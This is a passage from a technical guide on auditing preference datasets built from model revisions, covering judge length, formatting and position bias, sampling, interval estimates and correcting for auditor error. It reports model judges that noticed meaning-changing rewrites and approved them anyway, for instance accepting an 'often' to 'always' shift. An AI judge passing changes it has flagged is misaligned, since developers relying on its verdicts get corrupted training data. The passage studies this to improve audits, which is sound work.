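The formula uses average acceptance rates, but a judge's mistakes may correlate with the kinds of changes the reviser tends to make. If the reviser often lengthens answers and the judge favours long ones, long bad revisions pass more easily. The remaining errors then share a pattern, so the losses designed for random label noise won't correct for them.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured length bias with 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should have called a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama-3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

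Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in their 21 judges, including the same Llama and Gemini models. They correlated verdicts with differences in length across ordinary pairs of answers, which differ in many other ways. Soumik's pairs are fewer but more like a draft and its expanded revision, so they are probably the better guide here. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested 15 judges and found that the biased ones favoured answers that appeared to have more substance but penalised obvious padding. The strongest models were close to neutral. Revisions that add plausible but needless detail are therefore harder to filter out than rambling ones.

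Formatting had an even larger effect in Soumik's tests. Four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer with headings and lists to the same content in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Two people who read 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version only 57 per cent of the time. A revision that only adds headings could easily pass a filter that relies on one of those four judges.

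Position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first or second, is easier to control. Soumik found position bias scores of at most 0.04 using identical answers. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the gap between one position's share of wins and an even 50 per cent ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B, for which one position won about 69 per cent of comparisons. Qwen's verdicts barely changed when comparisons were repeated, so repeating them in the same order wouldn't expose the bias. If a pipeline always shows the revision second, position bias becomes a bias for or against revisions. Running each comparison in both orders and treating disagreement as a tie raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human labels by 4.7 points.

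Evidence on self-preference is mixed. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges of combined images and text tended to score their own answers higher. Soumik found that preferences between model families varied and didn't consistently favour the judge's own. Guey and Bougault found no effect of authorship on whether verified fixes were accepted. They note that earlier work found the bias most clearly in judgements of overall text quality, and that repeated self-refinement amplified it.

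When one model writes both the draft and the revision, there is no obvious reason for self-preference to favour either. In Refine-n-Judge, however, the first answers came from existing datasets, so the first comparison set Llama's own rewrite against text that Llama often hadn't written. This was the comparison in which the judge's verdict never changed. The rewrites may have been better, but self-preference would produce the same result.

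### What a filter throws away

The judge in the worked example rejects 250 revisions, 75 of which are good. Filters don't discard revisions at random, so they change what the dataset covers as well as making it smaller. The score threshold in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* drops solutions with fundamental errors when refinement fails to raise their scores, so the refined data mostly covers mistakes that were easy to fix. Similarly, a gate removes prompts whose drafts look safe.

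When training a model to imitate the outputs, the developer can fill these gaps by using the draft wherever the filter rejects the revision. Training a model to revise takes more care, because a filter that keeps only clear improvements produces a dataset of successful corrections. Training on that kind of data made Kumar and colleagues' model more likely to spoil right answers. The developer should therefore keep some of the cases where the filter rejected the revision, as examples of leaving a good draft unchanged.

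A rejected revision can also become the losing answer in a preference pair, with the draft as the winner. If the judge is reliable, each harmful flip it detects then yields a correct label. Refine-n-Judge's final comparisons would be a bad source of such pairs, because the judge's preference there was close to random.

Many pipelines keep no record of what they reject. CuratorKIT, an open-source library for preparing training data (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), writes every rejected example to a file, along with the reason and the step that rejected it. Developers can then check whether a filter removes one subject or kind of answer far more often than others.

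## How to audit a dataset built from revisions

An audit estimates a dataset's error rate by checking a sample of the finished data. It is needed even if the pipeline has a filter, because the filter's acceptance rate doesn't show how many of its decisions were wrong. For preference pairs, the main figure is the label error rate among decisive pairs.

### Drawing and judging the sample

A basic audit works as follows:

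1. The auditor draws prompts at random and takes one pair from each. Pairs from the same chain of revisions share text and often share errors, so they carry less information than unrelated pairs.
2. A script removes labels, version numbers and phrases such as "in this improved version", then puts the two answers in random order.
3. The auditor compares both answers with the strongest evidence available, such as an answer key, hidden tests or source documents.
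4. The auditor records which answer is better, a tie, or that the evidence doesn't settle it.
5. After the last verdict, the auditor restores the labels and counts harmful flips, recoveries and ties.

*ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026) describes a small audit of this kind for preference labels on shopping searches. Claude Opus 5 judged 45 pairs in random order and recorded every verdict before seeing any labels. Its verdicts matched 43 of the labels.

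Raters need a tie option because a forced choice between equal answers is nearly random, and about half of those choices would count as label errors. In the finance professionals' ratings of business briefs, Ling and colleagues found more than 70 per cent agreement on the best version for only 7 of 50 questions, and an essentially even split for 28.

Unsettled cases also need a separate count, because they may not be a random subset. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) reports that a model failed to give a readable classification for 8 of 200 prompts, all of them harmful prompts about self-harm. An audit that dropped those prompts would have left a gap in its coverage of self-harm.

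Auditors should report harmful flips and recoveries separately. *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical systems that both raise accuracy by 3 points. One repairs 3 per cent of drafts and spoils none, while the other repairs 13 per cent and spoils 10 per cent. Among pairs where only one version is correct, labels that assume the revision is better would all be right for the first system, but 43 per cent would be wrong for the second.

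### How precise the estimate is

Suppose an audit finds $k$ wrong labels among $n$ decisive pairs, so the observed rate is $\hat p = k/n$. The Wilson interval, which works better than the usual textbook formula when errors are rare, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence. For 40 errors in 400 decisive pairs, it runs from about 7.4 to 13.3 per cent. For the 43 agreements in 45 shopping pairs, it runs from 85.2 to 98.8 per cent.

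Even if a sample of 300 labels contains no errors, the dataset's error rate could plausibly be about 1 per cent. If 1 per cent of labels were wrong, a sample of that size would contain no errors about 5 per cent of the time, since $0.99^{300}$ is roughly 0.049.

The $n$ in the formula counts only decisive pairs, which can be scarce. On Llama-3.1-70B's yes-or-no questions, 91.4 per cent of pairs were ties, so an auditor would have to draw about 4,650 pairs to get 400 decisive ones. This is easy with an answer key, because a program can set aside the ties. For essays, a person has to read every pair, so the budget may cover only a few dozen decisive ones.

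### Sampling more where damage is likely

An auditor can find more errors with the same effort by concentrating on pairs where revision is likely to have made the output worse, such as those with high-quality drafts, large edits or large changes in length. Because the sample then overrepresents these pairs, the auditor must reweight it to estimate the error rate for the whole dataset.

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 pairs meet one of these conditions, and the auditor checks 300 from each group.

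| Group | Share of dataset | Harmful flips | Recoveries | Ties | Label error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 20% | 45 | 15 | 240 | 75% |
| Other | 80% | 6 | 36 | 258 | 14% |

Adding the rows gives 51 harmful flips and 51 recoveries, which suggests that half of the decisive labels are wrong. But high-risk pairs make up half of the sample and only a fifth of the dataset. Let $W_g$ be a group's share of the dataset, and $h_g$ and $r_g$ the shares of its sampled pairs that are harmful flips and recoveries. The reweighted label error rate is

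$$\hat E = \frac{\sum_g W_g h_g}{\sum_g W_g (h_g + r_g)} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.15 + 0.8 \times 0.02}{0.2 \times 0.20 + 0.8 \times 0.14} = \frac{0.046}{0.152}$$

or about 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 21 to 40. This isn't much more precise than a simple random sample of 600 would be. The advantage is that the auditor sees 51 harmful flips instead of about 28 and learns where they are concentrated.

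Every pair needs some chance of being selected, or the audit will miss errors outside the suspected groups. For *EditPPT* (2026), a slide-editing system, a reviewer focused later checks on pairs where an automatic probe and a trained model disagreed, but also checked a random sample of pairs that seemed clean.

The same weighting applies to the shopping audit, which took 15 pairs from each of three quality tiers. Both disagreements were in the lowest tier, so the overall agreement of 95.6 per cent describes the whole dataset only if the tiers are equally large.

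### Running known-good drafts through the pipeline

A random sample may contain few correct drafts that the reviser changed. To measure the damage directly, the developer can use a control set of drafts that have passed the strongest available check, run them through the unchanged pipeline, and count how many the reviser changes and how many it breaks.

If the pipeline edits 150 of 500 verified drafts and breaks 12, the false-alarm rate is 30 per cent (150 of 500), the breakage rate among these needless edits is 8 per cent (12 of 150), and the harm rate is 2.4 per cent (12 of 500), with an interval of 1.4 to 4.1 per cent. The false-alarm rate mainly reflects the critic, and the breakage rate reflects the reviser.

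The verified drafts should match the pipeline's normal work in difficulty and length. They should also actually be good, which is hard to guarantee. Farrag's later search found defects in 79 programs that had already passed a label audit. The control alone can't give a label error rate, because that rate also depends on how many bad drafts the reviser repairs.

A dataset that excludes good drafts can't show how often revision makes them worse. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had people edit model answers using other people's feedback. It left out answers that most annotators had rated perfectly helpful, on the grounds that editors couldn't meaningfully improve them. This is a sensible way to avoid needless edits, but it means the data can't show what editors would have done to those answers.

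### Testing the auditor with planted errors

An audit also needs a control, especially when the auditors are models. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) changed the meaning of one sentence in each of 80 short passages, for example by turning "some streams" into "all streams". One version left the rest of the passage unchanged, and in another, Gemma 4 31B reworded everything around the altered sentence. Four models then judged whether each version preserved the original meaning. None did, so every approval was a mistake.

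| Judge | Only the planted change | Planted change in a broad rewrite | Broad rewrite, judge given a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 44.7% | 79.2% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.4% | 77.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1.3% | 34.6% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23.1% | 0% |

The judge's checklist covered changes in claims, qualifications, negation, certainty, frequency, scope and cause. Without it, some judges noticed such changes and approved them anyway. DeepSeek, for example, accepted a rewrite that it described as containing a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift".

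A review of 24 rewrites found that 20 may have changed the meaning further, so the rewording alone may not explain the extra approvals. But the judges objected less, even though further changes should have given them more reasons to object. An auditor that catches errors in small edits can therefore miss the same errors in large ones, where revision may also do more damage.

The checklist may make judges too strict. With it, GLM rejected 8 of 77 passages whose only change was an added heading. Kaliutau didn't include full rewrites that kept the meaning, so the experiment can't show how often judges using the checklist would reject a good revision.

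### Correcting for the auditor's mistakes

If the auditor's error rates are known, the estimate can allow for them. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the chance that the auditor flags a wrong label, and specificity, $q_0$, is the chance that it passes a right one. If a share $\theta$ of the labels is wrong, the auditor flags a share

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends:

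$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose a model flags 80 of 400 decisive labels, or 20 per cent. On a set of labels checked by experts, it flagged 85 of 100 wrong labels and passed 92 of 100 right ones. The corrected error rate is (0.20 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.92 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.12 / 0.77, or 15.6 per cent. That means about 62 of the 400 labels are wrong. The model flags about 53 of those and 27 of the 338 right ones.

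The raw estimate of 20 per cent has an interval of 16 to 24 per cent. The corrected interval is wider, at about 7 to 23 per cent, because it also includes the uncertainty in the auditor's error rates. In this example, specificity is the largest source of uncertainty, because most labels are right and a small change in the false-alarm rate affects many of them. The method therefore starts with a pilot of about ten pairs with right labels and ten with wrong labels, and uses the results to decide how to divide the remaining expert checks between the two.

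The denominator, $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, is called Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect auditor and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the correction performs poorly when $J$ is small. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 when judging one model's answers but only 0.09 when judging another's. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11.

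Using one model's calibration for another can also reverse a result. In one of Fiedler's biology comparisons, shared calibration gave a high-confidence negative estimate for a difference in accuracy that was actually positive. A revision audit runs a similar risk if it calibrates the auditor on short edits and then uses it on broad rewrites. If the specificity in the worked example were 85 per cent instead of 92, the corrected error rate would be 7.1 per cent, less than half the first estimate. An audit with several groups of pairs should therefore calibrate the auditor separately for each group.

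The two-way formula covers only decisive pairs, but an auditor can also mistake a tie for a decisive pair. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pairs are ties, and 20 of the other 100 have wrong labels. If the auditor wrongly picks a winner in 5 per cent of the ties, favouring each side equally, the apparent label error rate among decisive pairs rises from 20 to about 29 per cent. Planted ties, such as reworded copies of the same answer, would reveal this problem.

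### Using training confidence to find suspect pairs

Some training methods assign each label a probability of being right, which auditors can use to choose pairs for inspection with little extra work. RE-PO calculates this probability from the model's margin and an estimate of the labeller's reliability, and Cao and colleagues show two of the pairs with the lowest probabilities.

One prompt contains a description of a South Korean film and requires a topic number from 1 to 14, with no other text. Both answers begin with the right number, 13. The answer labelled better then continues with a long series of further made-up problems, some with wrong solutions, while the one labelled worse adds only a short explanation. RE-PO gave this label a 3.7 per cent chance of being right. In the other pair, the prompt requires a single noun phrase, and the answer labelled better again continues with a long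 list of unrelated examples. RE-PO gave that label a 1.1 per cent chance of being right.

Both labels look wrong, but Cao and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how many low-confidence labels are wrong. To find out, an auditor would check a random sample of the flagged pairs and another of the unflagged ones. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports only a marginal gain in precision from keeping just the labels that a small classifier was confident about.

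Errors that share a pattern are the hardest to find this way, because the model learns the pattern and then rates labels that fit it as more likely to be right. In the earlier example with longer revisions, training gave correctness a weight of 0.85 and length a weight of 1.39. A wrong label that favours a longer revision therefore has a margin of 1.39 − 0.85, or 0.54, while a right label that favours a shorter revision has a margin of −0.54. With a labeller reliability of 90 per cent, RE-PO's formula gives the wrong label a 94 per cent chance of being right and the right label only 84 per cent. An auditor who started with the lowest-rated labels would check the right one first.

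Cao and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels. They didn't see this in their own experiments, which started from models that already had reasonable preferences.

### Published audits of preference data

Existing audits mostly examine pairs of independent answers. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 conversations from a widely used Anthropic dataset, each chosen by crowdworkers as the less harmful of two. Only 11.8 per cent were acceptable. In 44.5 per cent the model failed to perform, for example by writing nonsense, and 43.7 per cent were harmful but presumably less so than the alternative. The chosen conversation may still have been the better one, so these figures aren't label error rates, but they show why an audit should record whether the better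 answer is acceptable.

Automatic estimates of how many labels are wrong vary widely between datasets. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.44 per cent of PKU-SafeRLHF, 6.09 per cent of UltraFeedback, 38.97 per cent of the Anthropic dataset and 47.77 per cent of SHP, a set of human preferences. No person checked the flags. The method also treats each response as a separate example, but the better response in a pair can still look poor beside answers to other prompts. The high figures are therefore weak evidence that so many labels are wrong.

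Human auditors often disagree too. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators' judgements diverged on about 39 per cent of pairs in one dataset and 24 per cent in another. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, crowdworkers agreed with one another on 62 per cent of helpfulness comparisons and 61 per cent of harmlessness comparisons. If two people are equally accurate on every pair and make independent mistakes, 62 per cent agreement means each is right about 74 per cent of the time. An audit of open-ended text therefore needs at least two readers per pair.

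An audit needs human checks even when model judges agree. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) describes preference labels for grammar correction on which three model judges all agreed. Four people checked 50 of the labelled pairs and reached a consensus on 31. The label matched their consensus in 24 of those 31, or 77.4 per cent. When only one of the two answers was a rewrite, people preferred it 83.3 per cent of the time and the judges 66.7 per cent, so model judges can be biased against rewrites as well as towards them.

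Some audits come closer to revised data:

- For *RePair* (2026), people rechecked 800 edited training pairs of images and captions and found 92.5 per cent valid. They checked only pairs that the pipeline had already decided to keep.
- *PairPref* (2026) is a benchmark about when a user's stored preferences should affect an answer. Before an audit of 200 pairs, the researchers revised the situations in 107 of them. Two annotators then agreed that the label should point the other way in 16 pairs, all of them revised. They confirmed the label on all 93 unchanged pairs.
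- Half of the edit-preference pairs in *HelpSteer3* rank a person's edit above an unchanged copy of the original answer. That is an assumed label, though one with more support than usual, because the edit followed written feedback.

The closest match is the test set in *Return or Revise?*, where a model answered factual questions and revised its answers after reading retrieved passages. In one case, it correctly named Anne Boleyn as Henry VIII's second wife, then changed the answer to Anne of Cleves, although the top passage confirmed the draft. A model judge graded the answers to 25,870 questions against the accepted ones. Depending on the search method, revision corrected 9.3 to 13.4 per cent of drafts and turned 3.1 to 3.3 per cent from right to wrong. Labels that assume the revision is always better would have been wrong on 19 to 25 per cent of the pairs in which only one answer was correct.

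Kashani Motlagh and colleagues built their data to evaluate question answering, not to train a model on preferences. None of these audits gives a label error rate for a preference dataset made from a model's own revisions, so a developer using such a dataset has no published rate to rely on.

### Choosing what to do about the errors

The audit's results can support filtering, relabelling, a different training loss, or abandoning the assumed labels. Filtering is suitable when the errors are concentrated in a recognisable group. In the example with two groups, removing the 2,000 high-risk pairs would lower the label error rate from about 30 to 14 per cent, although the 14 per cent estimate is based on only 42 decisive pairs and the true rate could be between 7 and 28 per cent. Filtering also reduces the dataset's coverage, which may matter if the removed pairs are mostly good drafts from one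 subject.

Relabelling makes sense when the texts are useful and a judge is more accurate than the assumed labels. A judge that is right on 90 per cent of decisive pairs would help if 30 per cent of the assumed labels were wrong. If an audit found 40 errors in 400 labels, the choice would be unclear, because the interval for the labels' error rate, 7.4 to 13.3 per cent, includes the judge's error rate of 10 per cent.

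Reversing suspicious labels is cheaper. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on human labels and reversed the labels that disagreed with its scores, which made up 25 per cent of the Anthropic dataset and 20 per cent of a summary dataset. DPO gave better results with the reversed labels on both datasets. But a reward model trained on assumed labels can learn the reviser's habits, which can lead to the wrong labels being reversed. Reversing every label in the high-risk group would also mark the draft as better in every tie in that group, replacing a bias towards revisions with a bias towards drafts.

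A corrected loss works only if errors are fairly rare and unrelated to the content of the pair. The audit can supply the error rate that robust DPO requires, and comparing the separate groups shows whether one rate fits the whole dataset. Rates of 75 and 14 per cent show that it does not. Both Cho and colleagues and Qu and colleagues tested their corrections on labels swapped at random, so those tests offer little support for using a corrected loss here.

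The developer should drop the assumed labels if about half or more of the decisive ones are wrong, or if nearly all pairs are ties in which the revision has a consistent style. A judge can still compare the drafts and revisions as unlabelled candidates, and any answer that passes a reliable check can be used for supervised fine-tuning, whether it is a draft or a revision.
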